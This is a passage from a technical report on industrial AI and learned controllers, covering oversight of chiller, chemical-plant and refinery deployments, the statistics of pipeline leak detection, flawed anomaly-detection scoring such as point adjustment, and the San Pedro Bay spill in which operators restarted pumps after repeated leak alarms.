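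Unlike an operator's veto, automatic fallbacks work even when nobody is watching, but they respond only to conditions that someone thought to list. The conventional controls must also be able to handle whatever state the plant is in when they take over.

### Where learned controllers go wrong

A controller can be unreliable outside its training data even when its predictions look accurate. Trane's fixed rules responded to the same conditions in the same way, so the historical data held few examples of other responses. Luo and colleagues found that their early models often did not use the control settings and predicted the outcome from the state of the plant alone. These models did well on past data but were useless for deciding how many chillers to run.

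They found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing its response with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when one is enough should increase energy use. They then chose the model's inputs by hand and trained it only on data collected while BCOOLER was controlling the plant, although they had about ten times as much data from rule-based control. An operator watching the model's accurate forecasts on a screen would have been unlikely to notice the fault.

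Sensor drift is harder to judge. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. The 45 °F limit applied to the shared pipe, and BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. The setting looked wrong but was correct as long as the pipe sensor was accurate. If the pipe sensor had drifted instead, the water would have been too warm. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor would also have made the setting wrong until the model adapted to the new readings.

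Chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, and regain it as soon as someone cleans them. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data so far, which helps with gradual decline. But a day yields only about 300 examples, so after a cleaning most of the training data would still come from the dirty machine.

The reward can also leave out something that matters. BCOOLER's reward counted only energy, so the developers had to set limits to cover every other concern. To stop chillers from switching on and off too often, they allowed one change every two hours and used a separate set of rules to decide when to make it. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list everything that might make one unacceptable. Some of the limits they supplied conflicted, which the developers noticed because BCOOLER had no permitted settings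 left. A missing limit is harder to notice, because the controller keeps running and the energy bill looks good.

The reward in DeepThermal weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and reductions in nitrogen oxides at 0.2. The developers chose these weights because efficiency is the main concern of many power stations. People living downwind might prefer different weights, but an operator would see nothing wrong on the console, because the controller would be working as designed.

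### From advice to direct control

Google began with an advisory system in 2016. Operators told the developers that they had learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the system was writing its settings directly to the plant. So a company may move to closed-loop control because checking and entering advice is tedious, not only because the advice has proved reliable.

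The reported savings depend heavily on the baseline used. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Google's early claim of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy later drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement from direct control grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months, measured against the data centres' own past performance. This comparison cannot fully separate the controller's effect from other changes.

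The trials by Luo and colleagues were better designed. BCOOLER and the fixed rules ran the chillers on alternate days for three months at each site. The analysis excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The chillers used 9 per cent less energy under BCOOLER at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was near full capacity and there were fewer ways to run it. The paper reports faults with unusual openness, but it does not report how often people switched the system off or whether they were right to.

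The best-documented case in a chemical plant is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional control had failed to keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Engineers from ENEOS and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a controller on a simulator and checked its behaviour. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored. In January and February 2022 the controller ran the valves itself for 35 days, and it has now been in use for more than four years. Rule-based limits and the plant's existing alarms and safety systems stay active.

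Data from those six months could have shown whether operators exercise judgment. If recommendations came as often as the old manual adjustments, operators accepted or rejected about 17,500 of them. Engineers could have replayed the rejected ones on the simulator to estimate which were wrong. But the accounts from Yokogawa and Control Global give no acceptance rate and no count of bad recommendations.

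In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it, but some evidently did not feel free to do so without asking, and the run ended without a manual takeover. The operators are now comfortable with the controller, and the team puts its reliability at "100%". Years of good results may justify that confidence, but the theory of complacency also predicts it.

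The controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, but Yokogawa (2023) notes in a footnote that this counts only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa also reports in that announcement that the model could stay in use unchanged after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the company's later account, a new version started work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the model was less robust to changes in the plant than the announcement suggests.

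Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the core of a unit that removes acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less power. These are initial results from an evaluation that was still under way. Operators also intervened by hand much less often, though the announcement does not give the number.

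### Refineries and chemical plants since 2025

The Big West refinery in Utah runs a learned optimiser in closed loop on its debutaniser, a tower that separates petrol components from lighter hydrocarbons. Legrande (2025), a technical specialist at the refinery, describes it in the trade magazine PTQ with a co-author from the vendor, Imubit. The tower was too small and often flooded with liquid, so operators ran it cautiously, and results varied between operators. Imubit trained a neural network on plant data to act as a simulator, then trained the optimiser on hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. Some of these runs covered conditions the plant had never operated in, where a simulator trained on plant data is least reliable.

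Operators set the controller's targets and limits, and senior operators checked the simulator's predictions during development. The tower's throughput rose by 2 per cent. A second application, in the diesel section, estimates the fuel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire. Operators used to keep the flash point 5 to 10 °F above the required minimum, and more consistent estimates let them cut that margin by about 4 to 5 °F. The refinery makes more diesel as a result, but an error of a few degrees in the estimate, which would once have been harmless, could now put the fuel below the minimum.

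The article treats the operators' power to switch the system off mainly as an obstacle to adoption. It advises building the deepest trust with those who have "the ability to turn off the technology". Trust may well keep a good optimiser running, but it helps oversight only if operators lose it when the optimiser is wrong. Big West's training could help operators recognise such errors, because they learned how to interpret the controller's adjustments and could test scenarios on an offline copy. The article reports results for throughput, product quality and training, but not for how well operators tell good adjustments from bad ones.

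TotalEnergies began its AI pilot with Honeywell at Port Arthur in October 2024, on a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil with heat. The pilot tested four uses of AI, all of which left operators to take any action. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) gives a fuller account than most, based on a talk by Thomas Klein, a control engineer at the refinery.

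The first use was to predict drops in steam pressure, which can trip a compressor and force the plant to burn off gas. Warnings came 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators acted on at least two of them. In November 2025 Honeywell had reported five successful forecasts across the pilot, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Neither account gives the number of false warnings or missed events, so the reliability of the predictions is unclear.

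A second model in the pilot predicted when the coker's drums would be ready to switch. It was 75 per cent accurate, but switching also depends on conditions it did not cover, and TotalEnergies dropped it. A third model, which forecasts when to clean coke from the heater tubes, was also about 75 per cent accurate, and Klein considers it promising. It updates its forecast every two hours over a cycle of 28 to 30 days. If the accuracy figure refers to individual updates, about 84 to 90 would be wrong in each cycle. That might not matter for planning a cleaning weeks ahead, but it would make the model unreliable as an alarm.

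The fourth use advises operators how to respond to alarms, based on past events, earlier responses and plant diagrams. Klein mentions working with large language models, but the article does not specify which part of the system uses one. The company's experts approved the guidance, which covers more than 300 instrument tags. This means much of the checking happens before an operator under pressure sees it. Klein considers the guidance most valuable for new operators. They are also the least likely to notice when a past response does not suit the present situation.

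Honeywell (2026) went further in June by introducing a control system that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. It demonstrated the system at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates. In several pilots, the system's predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. In its announcement, Honeywell does not explain which decisions an operator has to approve, but it expects each operator to take on more responsibilities and less experienced people to run plants with the system's help. Both changes would make checking harder, since operators would have more to watch and less knowledge to judge it by. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) describes efficiency gains of up to 20 per cent at Ruwais as a potential indicated by the trial, not a measured result.

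Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, has kept its system in advisory mode at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers ran more than a million scenarios on a physics-based simulation checked against plant data, then trained fast models to reproduce the results. The simulation partly makes up for gaps in the training data, since historical records cover only a fraction of the conditions a plant can be in. Operators see the recommended operating point on a dashboard and make the final decision. In November 2026 Evonik reported that the first applications had cut steam use per unit of product by about 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. Operators presumably followed at least some of the advice, since ignored advice could not have saved steam directly, but the savings don't show whether they also rejected bad advice.

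The table gives the figure from each plant that comes closest to measuring oversight.

| Plant | Who carries out the changes | Closest figure to a measure of oversight | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS, Yokkaichi | Controller, after six months of advice | No manual takeover in 35 days | Whether any moves deserved one |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Several controllers | "Significant decrease" in manual intervention | How large, and whether the lost interventions were useful |
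| Big West, Utah | Controller, within operators' limits | 2% more throughput | When operators switched it off, and why |
| TotalEnergies, Port Arthur | Operators | At least two warnings acted on | Total, false and missed warnings |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Partly the system | 5–10 minutes' warning, averaged over several pilots | What operators did with the time |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Operators | About 6% less steam | Which advice operators followed |

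Nearly all of these accounts come from vendors, their customers, or trade coverage of their presentations. They are good evidence that the systems run in real plants, and reasonable evidence that the systems can save energy. But vendors and customers both benefit from success stories, and neither has much reason to publish cases where operators were right to reject a recommendation.

### Why few reported failures prove little

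None of these accounts describes an accident caused by a learned controller. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because unsuccessful projects are less likely to become case studies. Speakers at an industry panel in June 2026 attributed the caution of North American companies partly to earlier digital experiments that had not produced the expected results (Hydrocarbon Processing, *ChemE Day 1*, 2026). In research, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

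Luo and colleagues give a fuller account. In two three-month trials, they report stuck and drifting sensors, measurements in the wrong units, conflicting limits, software faults and a model that did not account for its own actions. Other learned controllers probably have some of these problems too. When a fallback works, the plant loses an hour of savings, and no regulator or journalist hears about it.

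When a machine-learning failure causes damage, investigators may not recognise it as one. They might find an overfull tower or a valve in the wrong position, and would need detailed logs to establish whether an operator, a conventional controller or a learned one had chosen the setting. If an operator had approved the setting, they might record human error. A database of AI incidents would omit the case unless someone had linked it to machine learning.

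Operating time has also been too short to rule out rare failures. The rule for error-free checks also applies to years of operation. After N years without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N a year. Yokkaichi's four years without a failure are therefore compatible with as many as three failures every four years. PTQ reports more than 90 refinery applications of the type of technology used at Big West. Even if 90 of them had each run for a year without a serious failure, the rate could still be as high as one serious failure per application every 30 years. Showing that the rate was below one every 10,000 years would take 30,000 failure-free years, which 90 applications would need more than three centuries to accumulate.

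## How well anomaly and leak detectors perform

A learned controller's mistakes may leave no record, but oil that leaks from a pipeline is usually found eventually, so records can show how often the leak detector found it first. In US records from 2010 to 2012, control-room data revealed about one in eight releases from oil and other liquid pipelines, and about two in five of the larger ones. Those detectors mostly used conventional calculations, not machine learning. Researchers have tested learned detectors mainly on small test plants, often with a scoring rule that gives random alarms high scores.

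### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

The simplest leak detector compares the flow into a pipeline with the flow out. Over any period,

imbalance = volume in − volume out − change in line pack

Line pack, the amount of liquid in the pipe, varies with pressure and temperature. With perfect instruments, the imbalance would stay at zero until a leak began and would then equal the volume lost. Real readings fluctuate, so the detector raises an alarm only when the imbalance passes a threshold.

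Changes in flow make the balance harder to calculate. Suppose a pipeline 100 miles long and 2 feet wide holds about 12.4 million gallons of oil and carries 10,000 gallons a minute. If a pump start raises the average pressure by 5 bar over ten minutes, the oil compresses slightly and about 4,300 more gallons fit into the pipe. For those ten minutes, about 4 per cent of the flow seems to disappear although nothing has leaked. The detector can correct for this from pressure and temperature readings, but a correction that is 10 per cent out leaves an error that looks like a leak of 0.4 per cent of the flow.

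*Pipeline Leak Detection Systems and Data Fusion* (2019), a survey, reports that comparing the flow into and out of a pipeline, corrected for line pack (the fluid stored in it), can find a 1 per cent leak in minutes. More elaborate models of pressure and flow can do it in seconds, but engineers have to tune them to each pipeline. The corrected balance fails when liquid does not fill the whole line. Leaks are harder still to detect in gas pipelines, because gas compresses so easily that a leak far from a sensor may hardly change the reading.

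The accuracy of flow meters limits all these methods. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Leak Detection Study*, a report for the US pipeline regulator, point out that metering errors are a percentage of the flow, so a busy pipeline can lose a lot of oil unnoticed. For example, Lakota Law, a group that campaigns against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, says in *Army Corps Confirms DAPL Leak Detection Shortcomings* that the US Army Corps of Engineers confirmed the pipeline's system cannot identify leaks below 1 per cent of the flow, which is 240,000 gallons a day.

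Engineers disagree about how low the limit could go. Shaw and colleagues wrote in a draft of their study that meters reliably accurate to better than about 1 per cent were hard to find. Two US oil-industry associations, API/AOPL (2012), replied that most meters used for billing are accurate to within 0.25 per cent. They added that, for statistical methods, a meter's repeatability matters more than its accuracy. This is a fair point, since software can subtract a constant error, but subtracting a drifting error could hide a slowly growing leak, which looks the same.

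### Adding up the evidence

A detector that judges each reading separately throws away information, because a small leak shifts every reading slightly in the same direction. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds those shifts up. For each new imbalance x, it compares the probability of that reading with a leak of size m and with no leak, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total S. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the step is

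S → S + (m/σ²)(x − m/2)

The total S rises when the imbalance is more than half of m, the size of leak the test is designed to detect, and otherwise falls. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches ln((1 − β)/α). When S falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the detector returns a result of no leak and resets S to zero. α is the chance that a test gives a false alarm, and β is the chance that it misses a leak of size m.

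Suppose the imbalance is measured once a minute with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the flow, and the test looks for a leak of 0.5 per cent with α = 0.001 and β = 0.05. The two limits are then about 6.9 and −3.0. A reading of 1 per cent adds 0.375 to the total, and a reading of −1 per cent subtracts 0.625. The table compares this test with simple thresholds on single readings.

| Rule (illustrative) | False alarms | Average time to find a 2% leak | Average time to find a 0.5% leak |
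|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm above 3% | 2 a day | 6 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Alarm above 4% | 1 in 22 days | 44 minutes | 3 days |
| Alarm above 5% | 1 in 6.6 years | 12 hours | 204 days |
| Sequential test | 1 in 17 days | 8 minutes | 50 minutes |

Raising a simple threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, most of all for small leaks. The sequential test does much better with the same readings, but it also takes longer to detect smaller leaks. If engineers set the test for the size of the leak, halving the leak makes detection take about four times as long: 13 minutes at 1 per cent of the flow, 50 minutes at 0.5 per cent and 200 minutes at 0.25 per cent. On the pipeline above, the smallest of these leaks would therefore spill the most before the alarm, about 5,000 gallons, compared with about 2,500 from the middle one and 1,300 from the largest.

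These figures assume that errors in successive minutes are unrelated. If a meter drifts until the imbalance averages 0.25 per cent without a leak, the running total no longer tends to fall. The share of tests ending in a false alarm then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 30 per cent, and the operator gets a false alarm every four or five hours.

A company can eliminate false alarms by requiring more evidence before the system raises an alarm, but the system may then miss real leaks. The draft study, as quoted by API/AOPL, described systems that no longer gave false alarms but gave "virtually no alarms of any kind", so that at best they would report large ruptures. The associations replied that this was not true of every company's pipelines. They also warned that too many false alarms can lead to the cry-wolf effect.

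### Learning what normal looks like

Both of those methods need someone to write down how the pipeline should behave. A neural network can learn this from records of normal operation instead. One common type, the autoencoder, squeezes all the sensor readings into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Another type predicts the next readings from recent ones. In either case, the detector adds up the errors:

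e = Σ ((xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the reading from sensor i, x̂ᵢ is the network's value for it and σᵢ is the usual size of the error. If the network's value for a pressure is 3.0 bar, the sensor reads 2.8 bar and the usual error is 0.05 bar, that sensor adds 16 to the total. The detector raises an alarm when e passes a threshold.

Engineers often set that threshold from normal data, for example so that 99.9 per cent of normal scores fall below it. A detector that calculates a score every second would then be in alarm for about 86 seconds of each normal day. Those seconds could form one long false alarm or dozens of short ones, which would be far more disruptive.

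The network can detect odd combinations of readings that no single alarm limit would catch. But it may also flag a new feedstock or an unusual start-up as a fault because the training data included nothing like it. If the training data include a fault that nobody noticed, the network learns to treat that fault as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studied this problem by comparing eleven detectors trained on contaminated data from a water-treatment test plant.

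### Who finds the leak first

Shaw and colleagues provide the best breakdown of detection in the field. They used the reports US companies filed between January 2010 and July 2012 on 197 releases along the routes of hazardous-liquid pipelines, which carry crude oil, fuels and liquefied gases. The larger releases in the table are 28 leaks from the pipe or its seam that exceeded the average of 29,230 gallons.

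| First to find the release | All 197 releases | 28 larger releases |
|---|---|---|
| Leak detector or other control-system data | 23 (12%) | 11 (39%) |
| Operator | 10 (5%) | 2 (7%) |
| Field staff, contractors and patrols | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Public | 45 (23%) | 3 (11%) |
| Emergency services | 14 (7%) | 5 (18%) |
| Others, including whoever damaged the pipe | 21 (11%) | 0 |
| Not recorded | 32 (16%) | 0 |

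The public found about twice as many releases as the detectors did. IRE's *Leak detection systems not providing as much protection* reports that InsideClimate News found something similar in a decade of federal data. API/AOPL objected that the detectors' overall share is misleading, because the form for the smallest releases has no question about how they were found. Leaving out the 32 reports with no answer raises that share only from 12 to 14 per cent.

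Their stronger point is that detectors found 39 per cent of the 28 larger releases. Most leaks are too small for a flow balance to find quickly. Half of the 132 releases from pipes and seams lost 1,004 gallons or less, which the illustrative pipeline above carries in about six seconds. But 28 releases is a small sample, and the true share could be anywhere from about 24 to 58 per cent. Even at the top of that range, people would have found about two in five of the larger releases first, without the detector's help.

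Some pipelines had no leak-detection software, which lowers these shares. Software that balances flows or models the pipeline was working in 86 of the 197 cases, and companies reported that it helped detect 17 of those 86, or 20 per cent. Among the larger releases, it helped detect 7 of the 16 that occurred while it was working.

The shares measure the detector and the operator together. If an operator dismissed an alarm and a farmer found the oil an hour later, the farmer could be recorded as the one who detected the leak. Shaw and colleagues write that procedures may have allowed operators to ignore alarms or restart pumps in several of the larger releases. The reports also cover only real releases, not false alarms, so they can't establish whether a detector with a high share was good at finding leaks or just raised alarms constantly.

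Detection was no better on gas pipelines. Control-system data gave the first sign of 21 of 141 releases from transmission lines, which carry gas over long distances, and 1 of 276 releases from local distribution networks. Emergency services were the first to identify 157 of the distribution releases.

The shares for liquid pipelines are more than 14 years old and may have improved since. *Leak Detection & Computational Pipeline Monitoring (CPM)* (Hernandez, 2025), a presentation from the Texas regulator, gives October 2024 as the deadline for older hazardous-liquid pipelines to have an effective detection system. At least 78 of the 197 releases were from pipelines without leak-detection software, though operators can also meet the requirement in other ways.

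A newer analysis, *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, covers 1,976 incidents on gas transmission and gathering lines from 2010 to 2024. How people discovered an incident varied with the cause of the failure and the type of pipeline, and was linked to how quickly the company shut the line down. Accounting for detection could reverse comparisons between companies. A company that looks harder for leaks may report more of them, so a low incident count may reflect poor detection rather than a sound pipeline.

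No single method covers every size of leak. *Improving Leak Detection System Design, Redundancy and Accuracy* (Shaw, Dutta-Roy and Rose, 2017), another study for the regulator, therefore recommends using several at once: inspections for tiny leaks, computer models for medium ones and pressure monitoring for sudden ruptures. According to the study, there is no "correct" minimum performance for a system, so a company should justify the standard it chooses and check that the installed system meets it. One way to check is to draw liquid out of the line and see whether an alarm follows.

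### Scores on industrial test beds

Learned detectors have no comparable field record. Researchers stage attacks on small plants and test the detectors on the resulting data. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes three popular datasets. SWaT comes from a water-treatment plant and has 51 variables, with abnormal conditions for 12 per cent of the test period. WADI comes from a water-distribution system connected to that plant and has 123 variables, with abnormal conditions for 6 per cent. HAI comes from real equipment combined with a simulation of power generation, with abnormal conditions for 4 per cent.

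*MAD-GAN* (2019) describes an attack on WADI in which the attacker changed a tank-level reading from 76 to 10 per cent, so the controller switched on a pump to fill the tank. An ordinary sensor fault could have the same effect, so some of what researchers learn from these attacks also applies to accidents. But a slow leak or a gradually blocked pipe may look quite different.

The usual score, F1, combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of abnormal moments that the detector flags:

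F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI for a detector built on a statistical model of normal behaviour. The WADI score was still the best of any method the paper tested on that dataset. The paper attributes the lower score partly to 3 of WADI's 15 attacks, which changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, and argues that such small changes fundamentally limit any detector that learns only from normal data. That seems too strong for attacks that last, because the sequential test above finds a leak of half a standard deviation in about 50 minutes. A brief disturbance of that size would be lost in the noise.

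Even the detector with the better score would raise many false alarms in a real plant. Its recall on SWaT was 0.766, so an F1 of 0.832 implies a precision of about 91 per cent. If the scores count individual seconds, it gave false alarms for about 1 per cent of normal operating time, or 15 minutes a day. In a plant that was abnormal only 0.1 per cent of the time, its precision would fall to about 7 per cent.

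### How random alarms get a high score

Many published scores rely on a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment within an abnormal event, the rule counts every moment of that event as detected. The rationale is sensible, since an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises the same detector's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85.

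The trouble is that long events are almost impossible to miss. Take a detector that ignores the plant and fires at random on 5 per cent of time steps. The chance that it fires at least once during an event of 100 steps is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent

Point adjustment raises the random detector's F1 from 0.07 to 0.84 if 12 per cent of the time is abnormal, as in SWaT, and every event lasts 100 steps. That is slightly above the 0.832 that a serious detector achieved. At one step a second, the random detector would also flag more than 4,000 seconds in a normal day.

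Longer events make the problem worse. SWaT's 36 attacks last about 1,500 steps on average. If every attack were that long, a detector that flagged 0.5 per cent of steps at random would score about 0.98.

Kim and colleagues exposed the flaw in 2022, and several reviews have since repeated the criticism. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) adds that point adjustment ignores delays, so an alarm in the last second of an event scores the same as one in the first. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) compares possible fixes. The table applies them to the detector that fires on 5 per cent of steps, again with 100-step events and 12 per cent of the time abnormal.

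| Scoring rule | F1 of the random detector |
|---|---|
| Count each step separately | 0.07 |
| Point adjustment | 0.84 |
| Point adjustment only if an alarm comes in the first 10 steps | 0.46 |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags at least 20% of the event | 0.07 |
| Count events for recall, but steps for precision | 0.22 |

The last rule suits an operator who needs only one warning, because it credits the detector for each event it catches but still penalises every false alarm. A limit on detection delay also matters when the operator has only minutes to act.

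*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) sorts scoring rules partly by how well they resist random alarms. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements for point adjustment on six general datasets, which included spacecraft and server records but none of the three industrial test beds. With every replacement, a single run of a random detector reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score on at most 11 per cent of the series in the main dataset.

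But researchers often run a method several times and publish the best result. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, it scored close to the best real detector on 98 per cent of series under affiliation-F1, one popular replacement. The same happened on 60 to 64 per cent of series under scores based on the ROC curve, which plots detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. A random ranking can do well on such a curve by luck when there is only one event to find. Scores based on precision and recall were mostly unaffected, because when abnormal moments are rare, nearly all random alarms are false. Lyu recommends using those scores and stating the number of attempts.

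Learned detectors may still be useful, but these papers show that a high F1 is weak evidence of that unless it is reported with the scoring rule, the number of runs and the result for random alarms.

### Does the alarm point to the right sensor?

Many detectors also list the sensors that contributed most to an alarm. The simplest list ranks sensors by the size of their terms in the error formula above. But automatic control spreads a disturbance around the plant. In the WADI attack, the false level reading started a pump, so the pump and the flow could look as abnormal as the level sensor.

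*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) presents a model meant to trace how a disturbance spreads between sensors. The model treats the links between sensors as having no direction, so working out which sensor was affected first still depends on knowledge of the plant's control logic, which a newcomer may lack.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for each of 24 SWaT attacks. The three highest-ranked sensors included all the faulty ones in 7 attacks and some of them in another 7. In the other 10 they included none, so an operator relying on the list would have looked in the wrong place. The ranking was still much better than chance, since three sensors picked at random from 51 would include a given faulty one only 6 per cent of the time.

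Such a list can shorten the average search but lengthen the search when the list is wrong. Suppose an operator has ten possible instruments to check, at five minutes each. Checking them in random order takes 27.5 minutes on average. If the operator starts with a list of three that is right 14 times out of 24, the average falls to about 20 minutes. But when the list is wrong, the operator spends the first 15 minutes on healthy instruments and needs 35 minutes in total, on average, to find the fault. This assumes that the operator keeps looking. A list that points to a meter with a history of drifting could do more harm, because the operator might blame the meter and dismiss the alarm.

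Leak detectors can also point to the wrong place. Meters at the two ends of a pipeline cannot locate a leak from the balance alone, as *Pipeline Leak Detection Techniques* (2009) notes. However, a sudden leak sends a wave of low pressure in both directions at the speed of sound in the liquid. If the wave reaches the two ends at times t₁ and t₂, the distance from the first end is

d = (L + v(t₁ − t₂))/2

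where L is the length of the line and v is the speed of the wave. At 1 kilometre a second, an error of one second in the time difference moves the estimated location by 500 metres. A control system that collected pressures only every five seconds could be wrong by up to 2.5 kilometres.

Leak detectors on gas lines make similar errors. *Technological foundations of management decision-making* (2025) describes a method that detects gas leaks of 5 to 10 per cent of the flow and locates them with an average error of about 1.5 to 2 kilometres over a 100-kilometre section. That is accurate enough to decide which section to shut, but a crew may find nothing at the marked spot even when there is a leak. A wrong location also misled the people responding to the San Pedro Bay spill.

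### What vendors report

Vendors advertise fewer false alarms, often without supporting numbers. In September 2026, the software company ControlRooms launched AI agents that look for abnormal combinations of readings across a plant and suggest responses. According to the company's announcement in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the system detects problems before conventional alarms do, "cutting through false positives". It is running at more than 30 plants, and one customer projects $25 million in extra annual earnings by 2030.

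Hernandez lists four measures for a leak detector: the smallest leak it can find, how often it gives false alarms, how accurately it estimates a leak's location and volume, and how well it copes with bad data. Similar measures for all four would be useful for a plant-wide detector, but the ControlRooms announcement includes none of them. Accounts of Honeywell's pilot at Port Arthur at least included warning times. In slides on leak detection, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2018), noted that systems don't always perform as vendors advertise, even after testing and tuning on the customer's own pipeline.

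A figure for false alarms alone would not be enough either. In the first table above, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 per cent of the flow removes about 98 per cent of false alarms, but it also increases the average time to find a 0.5 per cent leak from under three hours to three days. A vendor could truthfully advertise the reduction in false alarms without mentioning the slower detection.

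## Pipeline accidents in which a leak was indicated and pumping went on

A leak detector only limits a spill if someone acts on its alarm. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has reported on three US accidents in which operators had evidence of a leak for hours and either kept pumping or restarted the pumps: San Pedro Bay in California (2021), Marshall in Michigan (2010) and Main Pass in the Gulf of Mexico (2023). The control rooms relied on conventional leak detection or plain flow readings, and NTSB does not describe any of it as machine learning. Operators with a machine-learning detector would face much the same problem, because they would still have to decide whether an uncertain warning justified a shutdown.

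### San Pedro Bay: eight alarms in one night

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carries crude oil 17 miles from Platform Elly, off Southern California, to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across it in high winds and moved part of it up to 105 feet. Nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore. A crack grew in the damaged section and broke through about nine months later. NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes what happened next.

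The leak detector used a corrected flow balance and a "pattern recognition test". It also estimated the leak's location from a pressure meter at each end of the pipeline. If the pressure fell abnormally low, the pumps stopped automatically within five seconds. For smaller leaks, an operator had to stop the pumps.

On 1 October a tank that separates water from the oil malfunctioned, and the water content in the pipeline rose from the usual 0.5 per cent to about 50 per cent. Workers fixed the tank at about 16:00. The data link to shore had been dropping out all day, with six communication-loss alarms in one two-hour period. At 16:10 the leak alarm sounded, and the screen showed the location as "Mile 0", the platform itself.

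| Leak alarm | Minutes since last restart | Pump stopped | What the operators did before or at the restart | Pump restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | – | 17:10 | Let the line settle for half an hour | 17:40 |
| 17:52 | 12 | 17:53 | Searched the platform for oil | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | 12 | 19:42 | Rebooted the leak detector | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | 10 | 20:43 | Switched to the other flow meter | 21:12 |
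| 21:23 | 11 | 21:24 | Checked meters and valves | 21:44 |
| 22:01 | 17 | 22:33 | Kept the pump off for 42 minutes | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | 15 | About 02:20 | Compared the meters by hand, then sent out a boat | 05:11 |
| 05:28 | 17 | 06:04 | Asked for a search in daylight | Not restarted |

A pump ran for about 7 of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the final stop. At 08:09 the patrol boat's crew saw a slick about 1.5 miles long. The pipeline had lost an estimated 588 barrels, or 24,696 gallons, and the damage came to about $160 million. The first estimate of the spill was far higher, with a possible maximum of more than 144,000 gallons, according to the *2021 Pipeline P00547 Spill After Action Report* from California's emergency services office (Cal OES).

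### Why each alarm looked false

The operators blamed the water for many of the odd readings. The day operator also thought the first alarm was another communication fault, and told investigators that "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB later checked the alarm data and found no correlation between communication losses and leak alarms.

The third explanation arose because the detector gave the wrong location for the leak. A field operator checked the platform several times and found no leak. This ruled out a leak only at the platform, but the operators took it as a sign that there was no leak at all. Beta's own spill plan gave them reason to doubt the location. According to the plan, the location could be off by up to 5 per cent of the distance between the pressure meters, or almost a mile, even for a leak of more than 20 per cent of the flow, and the error grew quickly for smaller leaks.

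Most of the tests were sensible, but the operators drew the wrong conclusion from the results. Rebooting the software should have fixed the problem if the software had frozen, and switching to the other flow meter should have fixed it if the first had failed. The alarm came back both times. Each result made a harmless explanation less likely and a leak more likely, but the operators went on to look for another fault.

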